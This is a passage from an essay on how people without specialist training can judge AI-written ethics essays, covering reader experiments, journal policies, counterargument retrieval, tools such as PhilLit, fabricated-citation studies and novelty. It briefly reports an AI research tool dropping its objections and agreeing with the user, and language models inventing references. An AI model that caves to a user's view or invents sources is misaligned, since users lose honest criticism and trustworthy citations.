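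GPT-3 was much weaker than current models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Repeating the experiment with a newer model still wouldn't test whether readers notice omissions, because a hundred-word answer has little room for an objection and a reply. Practice may not help readers much with the original task. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Clark and colleagues, who tried to train people to recognise AI-written stories, news articles and recipes. Even the best training method didn't raise accuracy above 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

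### Ratings of moral advice

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American participants rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

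The ratings show that the public can find an AI's moral advice at least as convincing as an expert's. They don't show whether the advice left out an important consideration, because people can only mark down an omission if they notice it. An AI that merely sounds thoughtful could get the same ratings as one that reasons well. A newspaper column is also a poor substitute for a philosophical argument, because Appiah has to help someone with a problem in a few paragraphs and nobody expects him to answer every objection another philosopher might raise.

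Specialists are better placed to notice what is missing. Yascha Mounk, who spent most of a decade studying political theory, describes asking an AI to write an academic paper in his field in Persuasion's *The Humanities Are About to Be Automated*. He concluded that AI can now write convincing academic papers. This too is a report of perceived quality, and it comes from one reader who had overseen the paper's production. Mounk also needed his training to know what a publishable paper in political theory looks like, and someone who doesn't know the literature lacks that training.

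### The article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*

In 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude, Anthropic's language model. The thesis came from Simon Goldstein, an associate professor at the University of Hong Kong. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a guest post on Daily Nous, Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a doctoral student. He focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of Claude's prose, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest. The journal named Goldstein as the author and mentioned Claude's part in the acknowledgments at the end of the article.

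Later the same month, the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that both Goldstein and the editor in chief, Jason Brennan of Georgetown University, had described the publication as an experiment. Seth Lazar, an associate editor, shared the new policy online. According to the policy, academic journals have at least two functions: to spread new knowledge, and to identify and credential talented researchers. Researchers have many other ways to share what they know, but few ways to prove their talent.

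This reasoning is about careers, so an editor who accepts it could admire Claude's article and still refuse the next one. The ban is therefore not evidence that the article was derivative or ignored standard objections. The article's acceptance is some evidence against both, since a leading journal expects a contribution to the literature. But we can't tell from one success how often similar attempts would fail.

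Goldstein's part in the work makes the case even less useful to the judge. He chose the article's thesis, and someone who knows the field can often tell when a thesis is already taken, so much of the article's novelty may be due to him. He also corrected errors in Claude's drafts. Referees and readers saw only the version he had approved, whereas a judge with an essay straight from an AI has to deal with whatever a specialist would have caught.

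The case does show that Claude can write most of a publishable philosophy article under a specialist's supervision. But we can't tell from Goldstein's article alone what he contributed, because we don't know how it would have turned out without him. To learn what a specialist contributes, researchers could have philosophers and non-philosophers each supervise the same AI on the same questions, then send all the finished papers to referees who don't know which group supervised each one. If the non-philosophers' papers omitted more standard objections, this would suggest that the supervisors' knowledge accounted for the difference.

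### What editors have seen

Goldstein said openly that Claude had written most of his article, but editors usually have to guess whether an AI wrote a submission. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who edits a journal, described his experience in a comment under Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*. He believes that an AI could in principle write a worthwhile paper, but of the dozen or so submissions he had suspected, only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee. He identified another only after a referee had commented on it, and apologised to the referee.

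He complained that some papers carefully set up formal machinery and then never used it, and that others promised an argument but never gave it. About half seemed to claim that AI has built-in limitations and therefore can't know things or give testimony. He often saw an interesting idea in these papers and wished that somebody would write a good paper about it.

Daniel Greco, who had seen suspected AI papers as an editor and a referee, said in the same discussion that he had never thought one was good. He said they went on for pages saying very little or had other serious faults. Graham Harman had recently reviewed an article in which at least half the sentences were essentially comma-separated lists of terms. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, said in Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* that AI gives articles a "sheen"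 that makes them sound better even though "the underlying argument isn't quite there".

All of these editors and referees were reporting perceived quality, but the judge could have found some of the same faults, such as an unused formalism or a missing argument, without knowing the literature. This is encouraging as long as AI-written papers keep failing in such obvious ways. A paper with a complete argument but no reply to a well-known objection is harder to judge. We can't infer much from the editors' complaints about how common such papers are, because a paper with obvious faults gets rejected before anyone has to check its use of the literature.

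Editors can also describe only the AI papers they have noticed, so Easwaran's dozen would not include a good AI paper that looked human. He thinks that when a submission looks like a real paper throughout and argues for its point, a person is almost certainly thinking about the project. Jade Schiff replied that this will become less certain as AI improves. An editor who treats good work as a sign of human thought will also never count a good paper as evidence of what an AI can do alone.

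Authors also do not reliably tell editors when they have used AI. A commenter on another Daily Nous post cited a 2025 analysis by He and Bu, in which only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed AI assistance. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) argues that philosophers' debates about AI have neglected the structural problems facing scholars who use it openly. Editors and referees disagree about whether AI wrote individual papers. After about 20 minutes with a submission, one associate professor was completely convinced that an AI had written most of it, but the journal's editor was not.

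E-International Relations' *Reflections on Generative AI in Academic Writing* describes a similar difficulty in a neighbouring field. Submissions that were clearly part-generated sometimes contained insights worth publishing. The editors published some of these submissions, though they could not prove whether the writers had gone beyond the permitted uses of AI. After a few years the editor in chief was sick of reading AI text, which he found lifeless and formulaic, though a dull essay can still contain a new argument.

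Peer review can miss problems that are easier to check for than an unanswered objection. The Prindle Post (2026) discusses a critique in *Bioethics* in which Ognjen Arandjelović accuses an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* of "citation fiction" and proposes that editors check the integrity of references before publication. Anyone can look up that article's references, whether or not AI had any part in it. Noticing a missing objection requires someone who knows which objections to expect, and some referees now appear to have AI write their reports, according to Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*.

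### Whether authorship is evidence

Eric Schwitzgebel, who worked on the Dennett experiment, has since argued that readers have good reason to care whether a human wrote a text. His argument appears at length in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*. An essay presents evidence for a view, but readers don't have enough time or knowledge to assess it fully themselves, so they also need evidence about how good it is. Knowing that a human expert wrote the essay provides some, he argues, because experts currently think better than language models and choose their words with more sensitivity to the subject. He thinks this holds even if an AI would have written exactly the same text.

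He also explains why an expert's approval of an AI's draft isn't an adequate substitute. A writer has to search for the right word, but a reader easily accepts one that is roughly right. Experts may not know everything that guides their choice of words, so they can't check an AI's text for all of it. If he is right, specialists who approve an AI's drafts, as Goldstein did, will let through some things they wouldn't have written. Schwitzgebel therefore wants journals to reject AI-written submissions, though he doesn't oppose every use of language models in philosophical writing.

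One commenter reported giving Claude a half-written paper to continue and finding some of the resulting reasoning hard to follow. The commenter would have trusted a human author's passage to make sense and be worth the effort, but didn't have that trust in Claude's. A judge who doesn't know the literature will often have this difficulty, since an argument may be hard to follow because it is confused or because the judge lacks the background.

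Dale E. Miller objected that publication can make authorship much less important. If *Ethics*, a leading journal in moral philosophy, has published a paper, that alone is strong evidence that the paper is worth reading. Philosophers would say that publication "screens off" authorship if

P(*good* | *published*, *human author*) = P(*good* | *published*, *AI author*).

In that case, once readers know that the paper has passed review, knowing who wrote it tells them nothing more about its quality. Another commenter, writing as Grumpy Logician, denied that publication comes close to making authorship uninformative, because even top journals publish papers of very different quality and the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the reviewers have. Miller agreed that he would prefer a paper by a philosopher he respected, but saw less reason to prefer one by a human he knew nothing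 about. Journals would also have to verify who wrote what. Eli Alshanetsky expects them to fall back on authors' promises and editors' impressions, because AI-written text, unlike plagiarised text, has no source to trace.

Schwitzgebel's argument is plausible as advice about what to read, but it can't help the judge compare one AI essay with another. If AIs wrote all the essays, that is a reason to expect less of every one. The judge still has to find out which essay omits an objection and what the objection is.

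Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reports that the journal *Ethics* will not consider submissions that an AI has written or co-written, because AI tools can't take responsibility. Authors who ask an AI for a list of objections must disclose this, and the journal considers it plagiarism to present those objections as their own. The rule protects credit for finding objections, but an author who follows it can still miss the most important one.

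A co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* leans towards the opposite view in *Če se najboljši človeški in AI-recenzenti strinjajo, da članek dosega zastavljene standarde*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. The full headline is a question about why a journal should reject an article if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets the standards. The editors founded the journal to resist a narrowing of acceptable topics. They let authors publish under pseudonyms, so readers can't always know who the author is and sometimes lack the evidence that Schwitzgebel values. The journal has started using Pangram, a commercial AI detector, but this only addresses authorship. Editors who set authorship aside depend on reviewers to recognise omissions and old arguments.

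Brian Earp, editor in chief of *JME Practical Bioethics*, is preparing a special issue on doing ethics with AI. He has asked contributors to debate whether a well-prompted AI could produce a meaningful advance in the literature, and when a journal should publish it.

### An experiment on missing objections

None of these experiments and cases measured how often a strong reasoner without specialist knowledge notices that an ethical argument leaves a standard objection unanswered. The *AI Philosophy Competition*, which Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are organising, won't either. Entrants have until 31 October 2026 to submit essays written mainly by AI, each with a report on how they produced it. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and other specialists, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January. The competition should show what philosophers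 think of the best current AI essays, and the essays could also be used to test people who are not philosophers.

Researchers would first need an answer key. Before seeing the essays, specialists on opposing sides of perhaps 20 ethical questions would independently list the objections that any serious defence must answer. The researchers would keep only the objections that both sides consider standard. They should not ask which positions philosophers have refuted, because that is as disputed in the philosophy of mind as it is for expressivism. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman (2026) writes that functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, was "a dead letter" before enthusiasm for AI revived it. A commenter replied that it was the most popular view in the PhilPapers survey.

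Another commenter, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophers can still accumulate knowledge of which problems each theory faces. One problem for behaviourism, which identifies mental states with dispositions to behave, is Hilary Putnam's case of the super-spartans, imaginary people who feel pain but never show it. The answer key should contain facts of this kind.

The researchers would then prepare several versions of each essay. An essay arguing that well-off people must give away most of their income might appear in these versions:

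- one that answers the objection that such a morality demands too much;
- one that omits this objection and spends the same number of words on easier ones;
- one that mentions "demandingness" but gives no real reply;
- one that answers the objection without using its usual name.

Each participant would read only one version, so nobody could find the omission by comparing texts. The third and fourth versions would show whether readers were checking the argument or just looking for familiar words.

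The participants would form three groups: strong reasoners from outside philosophy, such as lawyers and engineers; philosophers who work on other subjects; and specialists on the question. If the non-specialist philosophers did as well as the specialists, general philosophical training would probably be enough. If they did no better than the non-philosophers, knowledge of the particular debate would matter most.

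Participants would first decide whether the essay leaves an important objection unanswered and, if so, state it. Specialists who did not know which version the participant had read would check whether the stated objection matched the answer key. A participant might also raise a good objection that is not in the key, so the specialists should assess any such objection before marking it wrong.

The researchers would need to include complete essays, because a reader who declares every essay incomplete will never miss an omission. Let *q* be the share of essays that omit a standard objection, *h* the share of incomplete essays that readers correctly call incomplete, and *f* the share of complete essays that they wrongly call incomplete. When a reader passes an essay as complete, the probability that it has an omission anyway is

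*q*(1 − *h*) / [*q*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose half of the essays have an omission, and readers catch 40% of these while wrongly failing 20% of the complete ones. An essay that they pass still has a 43% chance of an omission, so their approval lowers the risk only slightly from 50%. If they caught 90% of the incomplete essays and still wrongly failed 20% of the complete ones, the risk would fall to 11%. The researchers should report the results for each question as well as the average, because difficulty can vary widely. In the Dennett experiment, the specialists were right 80% of the time about Chalmers and only 20% of the time about robots.

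A test of whether people can recognize new arguments would need arguments whose history is already known. Researchers could take little-known arguments from old books and journals, restate them in modern prose, and mix them with arguments from very recent papers that specialists consider new. Participants would say which arguments they thought were new and how confident they were. If they called the old arguments new as often as the recent ones, they would only be identifying arguments they had not read before.

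## Searching the literature for objections

Someone who doesn't know the standard objections to an argument can still look for them in philosophy journals, books and encyclopedias. Search engines and AI research tools cover part of this literature. The judge states the argument's claims, turns them into queries, retrieves texts, reads them, and decides whether any objection in them applies to the argument. The judge can miss a relevant objection at any of these steps.

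### From the essay to the objection

Suppose an AI writes an essay about a rescuer who can save either one stranger or five others. It concludes that the rescuer should toss a coin. John Taurek defended this conclusion in 1977 in "Should the Numbers Count?", and moral philosophers have argued about it ever since. The judge has never heard of Taurek and begins by writing out the argument:

1. Each of the six people would lose about as much by dying.
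2. Nobody would lose more than one life.
3. Losses to different people don't add up to a larger loss.
4. So the deaths of the five would not be a greater loss than the death of the one.
5. The rescuer should therefore give everyone an equal chance of survival.

An essay can easily rely on claim 3 without stating it. A judge who doesn't notice will look for objections to coin tossing and miss the large literature on whether losses add up. Asking the AI to list its premises is quicker, but the AI may leave out claim 3 too.

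Next, the judge needs search terms. The obvious query is something like "fair to flip a coin to save one person or five", but philosophers mostly discuss the question under "aggregation" or "the numbers problem", and they call one well-known objection the tie-breaker argument. A judge who doesn't know the literature is unlikely to know these terms. This is probably the judge's most serious obstacle, because it isn't apparent from the search results. The search returns a page about trolley problems and fairness, and the judge may conclude that nothing else has been written on the question.

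The usual remedy is to search again using terms from the most relevant text the first search found. That text's references lead to earlier work, and most academic databases also list later works that cite a given paper. Once the judge has found Taurek's article, these lists make the replies to it easy to find. A language model can also help by translating a plain description into technical terms.

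The text that contains the objection may still be missing from the collection. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed the tie-breaker argument in books published in 1993 and 1998. If the rescuer can save either of two strangers, tossing a coin seems fair. If a third stranger then joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the third person's life has made no difference to the decision, and that person can reasonably complain. A database may list Scanlon's book without containing any text from the relevant chapter. Encyclopedias are easier to search but also have gaps. Himmelreich and Meyer, in *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?*, call the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excellent when it has an article on the topic, but warn that it doesn't cover everything and that entries can lag years behind the latest work.

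The judge then has to read what the search has found. Summaries are tempting but can leave out important qualifications. Someone summarizing Taurek in one line might write that the number of lives never matters, but he allowed that it can matter, for example when a rescuer is using equipment that belongs to everyone in danger. A judge who relied on that summary might accuse the AI of ignoring a difficulty that Taurek had already dealt with.

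Finally, the judge has to decide whether the objection applies. Suppose the essay recommends a weighted lottery instead of a coin toss, giving a group of *n* people a chance of *n*/(*n* + 1) against a single person. Adding a second person raises the group's chance from 1/2 to 2/3, and a group of five has a chance of 5/6. Each person's presence makes a difference, so the complaint in the tie-breaker argument no longer applies. The essay would face other objections, which the judge would have to search for separately.

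### Searching by argument

Much of this work would be unnecessary if the judge could submit a whole argument and get back the best reply to it. Wachsmuth, Syed and Stein (2018) tried to build such a system in *Retrieval of the Best Counterargument without Prior Topic Knowledge*. They collected 6,753 pairs of points and counters from 1,069 debates on idebate.org, a website where contributors write points for and against a proposal and attach a counter to nearly every point. They assumed that the attached counter was the best available reply, and the system had to find it among other arguments from the site.

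They guessed that the best counterargument discusses the same aspects of a topic but takes the opposite side. Detecting the opposite side was difficult. They tried comparing how positive or negative the two texts sounded, but tone had almost no correlation with which side each text was on. They also checked whether opponents use different words, and found that a candidate was more likely to be the right counterargument if it shared more words with the argument.

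In the end they compared each candidate separately with the argument's conclusion (*c*) and its premises (*p*). They measured similarity in words, *w*, and in embeddings, *e*, which are lists of numbers that represent meanings, so that "doctor" comes out close to "physician". Their most successful score was

0.9 × [(*w*<sub>c</sub> + *w*<sub>p</sub>) + (*e*<sub>c</sub> + *e*<sub>p</sub>)] − 0.1 × [max(*w*<sub>c</sub>, *w*<sub>p</sub>) + max(*e*<sub>c</sub>, *e*<sub>p</sub>)].

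The left-hand bracket rewards overall similarity, and the right-hand one penalises a candidate that is too close to either the conclusion or the premises. On word scores alone, a candidate with similarities of 0.5 to the conclusion and 0.5 to the premises gets 0.85, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.81. The second candidate may just be restating the conclusion.

When the system searched all 2,801 arguments in the test set, it ranked the right counterargument first 32.4% of the time and 15th on average. Random guessing would almost never have picked the right one. When the candidates were only the opposing arguments in the same debate, 7.6 on average, a variant of the score was right 60.3% of the time, compared with 13.1% for guessing. When searching the whole test set, the system was right for 38.8% of the arguments in philosophy debates, 46.7% in sport debates and 12.1% in free speech debates.

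These figures probably overstate how well the method would find philosophical objections. The counters on idebate.org respond directly to particular points, so they use the same words. Scanlon, writing in 1998, wasn't responding to an AI's essay, so his wording may overlap with it less. Wachsmuth and colleagues also studied only counterarguments that support the opposite conclusion, and many philosophical objections don't. For example, Michael Otsuka argued in 2000 that the tie-breaker argument covertly adds people's claims together, which Scanlon's theory was supposed to avoid. This helps defenders of the coin toss, but Otsuka's article doesn't argue for tossing coins, so a search for the opposite conclusion could miss it.

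Later systems do better on the same data. In *Revisiting the Role of Similarity and Dissimilarity in Best Counter Argument Retrieval*, Shi, Cao and Nguyen (2023) trained a neural network to shortlist similar arguments and then pick the one that best opposes the original. It was right 48.86% of the time with a shortlist of ten. When they removed the part that measures the difference between the two texts, accuracy fell to 13.4%. They acknowledge that the system can't explain how a counterargument attacks the argument, which is what the judge most needs to know.

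Most current search tools use much larger embedding models, which accept an instruction such as "find statements rejecting this claim". *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested three of them and found that they match the topic but largely ignore the instruction. Even with the best model, 39.7% of the results were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Additional training cut this to 2% on held-out examples from the same dataset, and from 33.5% to 3.9% on a different one. But the trained models gave so much weight to words like "refutes" that they returned more arguments about other claims. Training on a more varied mixture of examples reduced this side effect. Adding a standard reranker, a second model that reads the query and each result together, only cut the share of wrong-side results from 39.7% to 38.5%.

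A judge can tolerate some of these mistakes. If a system asked for objections returns a text that defends the essay's position, the judge should still read it, because serious defenders describe the objections they are answering, often more carefully than the critics did. The mistakes do more harm when an AI reads only the first ten results, because four supporting texts may have pushed the important objection down to number twelve.

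### Quiggin's ravens

AI research tools now combine these methods. A language model writes the queries, reads some of the results, searches again and produces a report. In *Ravens and robots*, the economist John Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2026) describes how one of these tools, OpenAI's Deep Research, found a forerunner of one of his arguments. The argument was about probability, not ethics, but Quiggin was in much the same position as the judge because he was working in a part of decision theory he didn't know well.

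The philosopher Carl Hempel noticed that "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "every non-black thing is not a raven". A white shoe fits the second sentence, so it seems that seeing one should make us slightly more confident that all ravens are black. Most philosophers who have written about this paradox accept the conclusion and say the effect is tiny. Quiggin replied by imagining a world with one raven and one shoe. If their colours are independent, we learn nothing about the raven's colour by looking at the shoe.

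Quiggin described his argument to Deep Research in his own words. According to its report, the statistician I. J. Good had put forward a more complicated version in the 1960s, which hadn't settled the dispute. A keyword search for "shoe" and "raven" would probably have found the paradox, but Quiggin would then have had to recognise his own argument in somebody else's.

Whether Good was a forerunner depends on how closely the arguments have to match. In his best-known example, from 1967, we know that we live in one of two worlds. The first has a hundred black ravens, no other ravens, and a million other birds. The second has a thousand black ravens, one white raven, and a million other birds. If we pick a bird at random and it is a black raven, we are probably in the second world, because black ravens are about ten times as common there. So seeing a black raven can be evidence that *not* all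 ravens are black. Good and Quiggin both show that what we can learn from an observation depends on what we already know about the world. But the judge would have to read Good to see that his raven counts against the claim, whereas Quiggin's shoe is irrelevant to it.

A commenter on Quiggin's post, oldster, objected that Quiggin should have started with the non-black things and checked whether any were ravens. Suppose that in Quiggin's world the raven and the shoe each have an even chance of being black, and we pick at random from whatever is not black. If the raven is black, we can only pick the shoe. If both are non-black, we pick the shoe half the time. Picking the shoe therefore raises the probability that the raven is black from 1/2 to 2/3. Quiggin's argument works if we set out to look at the shoe, but not if we set out to look at something non-black.

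Deep Research at first defended the mainstream view vigorously, which made Quiggin refine his position. It eventually agreed with him, as he says language models usually do. A judge who debates such a tool should write down its objections before the debate starts, because its later agreement is poor evidence that the judge has answered them.

### PhilLit

Himmelreich and Meyer, philosophers at Syracuse and Hamburg, announced PhilLit, a research tool for philosophy, on Daily Nous in February 2026. It is open source, runs on Claude, and is designed for people who need an overview of an unfamiliar debate. It searches the Stanford Encyclopedia, PhilPapers (a large index of philosophical work), Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, arXiv and CrossRef.

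The user enters a topic or question. One AI agent divides it into areas, others search each area, another plans the overview and another writes it. The overview is 3,000 to 4,000 words long, organised around the main debates and positions, and comes with an annotated bibliography. Himmelreich and Meyer estimate that a review costs 9 to 13 US dollars on average for users who pay by usage, and nothing extra for those who already subscribe to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Installing the review tool takes some familiarity with the command line.

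The overview may be most useful to the judge as a source of vocabulary. Someone who asked PhilLit whether losses to different people add up would probably learn the word "aggregation" and several names. The judge should ask about particular claims in the essay, since an overview of "the ethics of rescue" might not cover claim 3.

PhilLit checks titles, authors, journals, volume numbers, pages and years against bibliographic databases, and removes any detail it can't confirm. According to its developers, a bibliography may have gaps but won't contain fabrications, which are a real weakness of general chatbots. But a correct bibliographic entry shows only that a work exists. PhilLit could give the right journal and year for Taurek's article and still misreport his view as the claim that numbers never matter. Somebody has to compare the description with the article to catch that mistake.

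Himmelreich and Meyer say that a literature review should be comprehensive, perceptive, and accurate in both its references and its interpretations, but that they don't know how far PhilLit's reviews meet this standard. They planned two validation studies in which philosophers would assess reviews of topics they already know well. No results from either study appear to be public as of early October 2026. Even good results would need to be interpreted with some care, because a judge who doesn't know the literature can't notice, as an expert easily can, that a review has left out a famous paper.

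In the comments under the announcement, Dan Dennis said that ChatGPT missed a great deal in his literature searches because it couldn't read books or journals behind a paywall, and he asked whether PhilLit had the same problem. Others suggested adding an archive of papers in the philosophy of science, and worried that such tools would reinforce the existing advantage of prestigious work. Himmelreich replied that they had not corrected for such biases, but expected the tool to work better than asking colleagues and following citations.

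The philosopher Richard Y Chappell reported that his first review cost slightly over 20 dollars. The agents doing the searching never received the access key for one of the search services, so they used the other databases. Chappell found out because Claude noticed the problem, though too late to fix it for that run. Another user might have received a polished review without learning that part of the search had failed. The judge should therefore record which sources a tool searched and with which queries.

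### Invented references and misread ones

Alexis Demas's article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, which was accused of "citation fiction", criticised the Enhanced Games, a sporting event that allows performance-enhancing drugs. According to Arandjelović (2026), in *Against moral panic and citation fiction*, several of the article's references looked like high-profile clinical studies of these drugs but did not exist. The article also cited genuine sources for conclusions they don't support.

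The journal has since retracted the article. Information for Practice's *Retraction* (2026) reproduces part of the notice, which appeared in July. The author told the journal that they had written the text themselves but used generative AI to understand the sources, and had not adequately checked the references. The journal treated using AI with so little oversight, and without declaring it, as a form of misrepresentation.

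In an editorial quoted in Gibson's *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy* (2026), Udo Schuklenk wrote that the automated reference check at *Bioethics* would have stopped the paper before peer review. It probably would have caught the non-existent studies. But a check of this kind can't show whether a genuine study supports the sentence that cites it, which Arandjelović could judge because he had read the studies.

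Several groups have measured how common invented references are, mostly in biomedicine and computing. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large studies. Topaz and colleagues, in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The share of papers with at least one rose from about 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. Leiter Reports' *Frequency of fabricated references (probably AI generated) in biomedical papers* (2026) quotes the study's total of 97.1 million verified references, so roughly one in 24,000 was invented. Zhao and colleagues, using four other collections of papers, estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. Differences in methods and fields may explain some of the very large gap between the two studies.

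Invented references have also increased in smaller fields. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The study started with 464 suspicious references from several publications but could confirm only 30 as invented, so a judge shouldn't accuse an AI of making up a source just because a database search fails to find it.

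None of these studies covers philosophy, and all of them count references in papers that authors, referees and editors had supposedly checked. An essay straight from an AI has had no such checks. The studies also don't measure how often authors misdescribe real sources, which is harder to count and matters more to the judge.

The judge can ask the AI for the passage in which the author makes the objection, then find it in the original and read the pages around it. If the judge can't find the text, the objection may still be worth putting to the AI, but the judge doesn't yet have evidence that specialists expect an answer to it.

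### What an empty search shows

If the judge finds no serious objection after this search, how reassuring that is depends mainly on the search's recall, which here means the chance that it would have found such an objection if one existed.

If 60 out of 100 essays face a serious objection that specialists know about, a search with 20% recall finds an objection for 12 of them and misses it for 48. The search also finds nothing for the other 40 essays, assuming that the judge never mistakes an irrelevant text for an objection. So 48 of the 88 essays with empty searches, or 55%, still face an objection, which is only slightly below the 60% the judge started with. If recall is 80%, only 12 of the 52 empty searches are misses, and the probability falls to 23%.

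This is the same calculation as for readers who pass an essay as complete. If *p* is the probability before the search that a serious known objection exists, *r* is the recall and there are no false alarms, the probability after an empty search is

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)].

The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either number for ethical essays by AIs. The table shows how much they matter.

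| Recall | Starting at 30% | Starting at 60% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 55% | 88% |
| 50% | 18% | 43% | 82% |
| 80% | 8% | 23% | 64% |
| 95% | 2% | 7% | 31% |

The right-hand column is probably the most realistic for a famous controversy, where almost every position has well-known critics. If a search finds no objections to an essay on such a question, that is better evidence that the search failed than that none exist.

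Recall is also likely to be lower than it feels, because a search can miss an objection at any of the five steps, from stating the claims to recognising that the objection applies. If the objection has an 80% chance of getting through each step, the judge will find it only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). An empty search would then lower the probability that the literature contains an objection only from 60% to 50%.

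An argument often faces several objections, and a search finds nothing only if it misses them all. With three objections and an independent 20% chance of finding each, it misses all three 51% of the time, and the 55% falls to 43%. But the chances are rarely independent. If all three objections are in articles about "aggregation" and the judge never searches for that word, the search will miss all three. For the same reason, a second search adds little if it uses the same terms, or if the AI running it tends to overlook the same things as the first.

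False alarms make an empty result less reassuring. Suppose the judge wrongly identifies an objection to 30% of the 40 essays that don't face one. The search then finds nothing for only 28 of them. With a recall of 80%, it still misses objections to 12 other essays, so the probability of an objection after an empty search is 30% instead of 23%.

Published recall figures don't transfer easily to this problem. The best model that Sparacino and colleagues trained found 95% of the right arguments on held-out data when it returned exactly as many results as there were right answers. But the researchers knew how many right answers there were, and that all of them were in the collection. A judge searching the philosophical literature doesn't know how many relevant objections exist or whether the collection contains them. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they try to find every study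 of a treatment. In *Uses for large language models in systematic literature searching*, an overview of the evidence up to August 2025, Klerings notes that such searches need high recall and should be as transparent and reproducible as possible. Klerings also reports that assessments of language models for this work have been mixed.

A search would need a recall of about 96% to reduce the risk from 60% to 5%. The judge has no reason to assume a recall near that level without a known-answer test of the search. Before such a test, the judge can report that the search found no objection and list the claims, search terms and databases it covered. A specialist who reads the report can then see that "aggregation" is missing from the list.

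## Deciding whether an argument is new

A search for objections to an AI's argument may also turn up earlier versions of it. The judge has to look for these before deciding whether the AI has added anything. They can be harder to recognise than objections, because an earlier author may have reached a different conclusion, used different words or made the point only in passing.

### What can be new in an ethical argument

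New arguments rarely reach new conclusions. People had defended abortion long before 1971, when Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist who would die unless they stayed connected for nine months. This new case let her grant that a fetus is a person and still deny that a woman must carry it to term. In 1984, Blackburn gave a new reply to a known objection. An author can also support an old conclusion with a new premise, or apply a known argument to a new question, such as whether hospitals should toss coins to allocate ventilators.

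Old ideas can also form a new combination. In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi argued that people with an equal chance of occupying any position in society would choose the society with the highest average welfare. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined a similar choice behind what he called a veil of ignorance. The people in his version don't know the odds, and they choose by maximin, a rule from decision theory for making the worst outcome as good as possible.

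Suppose one society gives its three members welfare levels of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives all three members 5. Harsanyi's people choose the first society because its average is 7 rather than 5. Rawls's people choose the second because its worst position is 5 rather than 1. Rawls compared shares of goods such as income, not welfare, but the contrast is the same. Choice under ignorance and maximin were known before 1971, but Rawls combined them into a case against utilitarianism that philosophers still argue about.

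Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, count a research idea as novel if it introduces a new element, combines known elements in a new way or applies them in a new context. This definition fits ethics reasonably well, but it makes novelty easy to achieve, and new wording is even easier to produce. Applying each of 30 moral principles to each of 200 practical questions would yield 6,000 possible essays. Nobody has written most of them, and few would be worth reading.

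An argument makes a real contribution if it raises a question that specialists didn't already have to answer. After Rawls, defenders of maximizing average welfare had to explain why people who don't know their own position in society should risk a bad one for the chance of a good one. If an AI were the first to apply maximin, the rule of making the worst-off as well off as possible, to allocating ventilators, its argument might give them nothing further to explain.

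Whether an argument is historically new depends on what counts as an earlier version of it. If we describe Rawls's argument as "people choose a society without knowing their place in it", Harsanyi had already used it, and before him another economist, William Vickrey, had described a similar choice in 1945. If we include maximin and the principles of justice that Rawls derived, his argument was probably new. Almost any argument can be made to look old or new by changing how much detail the description includes, so the judge has to say which part of the argument is supposed to be new.

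### Old ideas under new names

Even specialists can miss an idea's earlier source if nobody asks them to look for one. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 language technology researchers a total of 50 AI-written research documents. They told the researchers to assume that the AI had copied its ideas and to find the source. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of the documents, on the researchers' own topics. The other 14 were examples that two other teams had published to showcase their systems.

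The researchers scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that the AI had taken much of the method from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. The researchers gave 36% of the documents a 4 or 5, and the authors confirmed this for 24%. Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach some authors.

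One AI proposal described a "resonance graph" where an earlier paper had a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of its method matched that paper too. The paper's authors confirmed the match. Reviewers in a previous experiment had read the same proposal without noticing the overlap. Their task was to judge how novel and feasible the ideas were, and on average they rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones.

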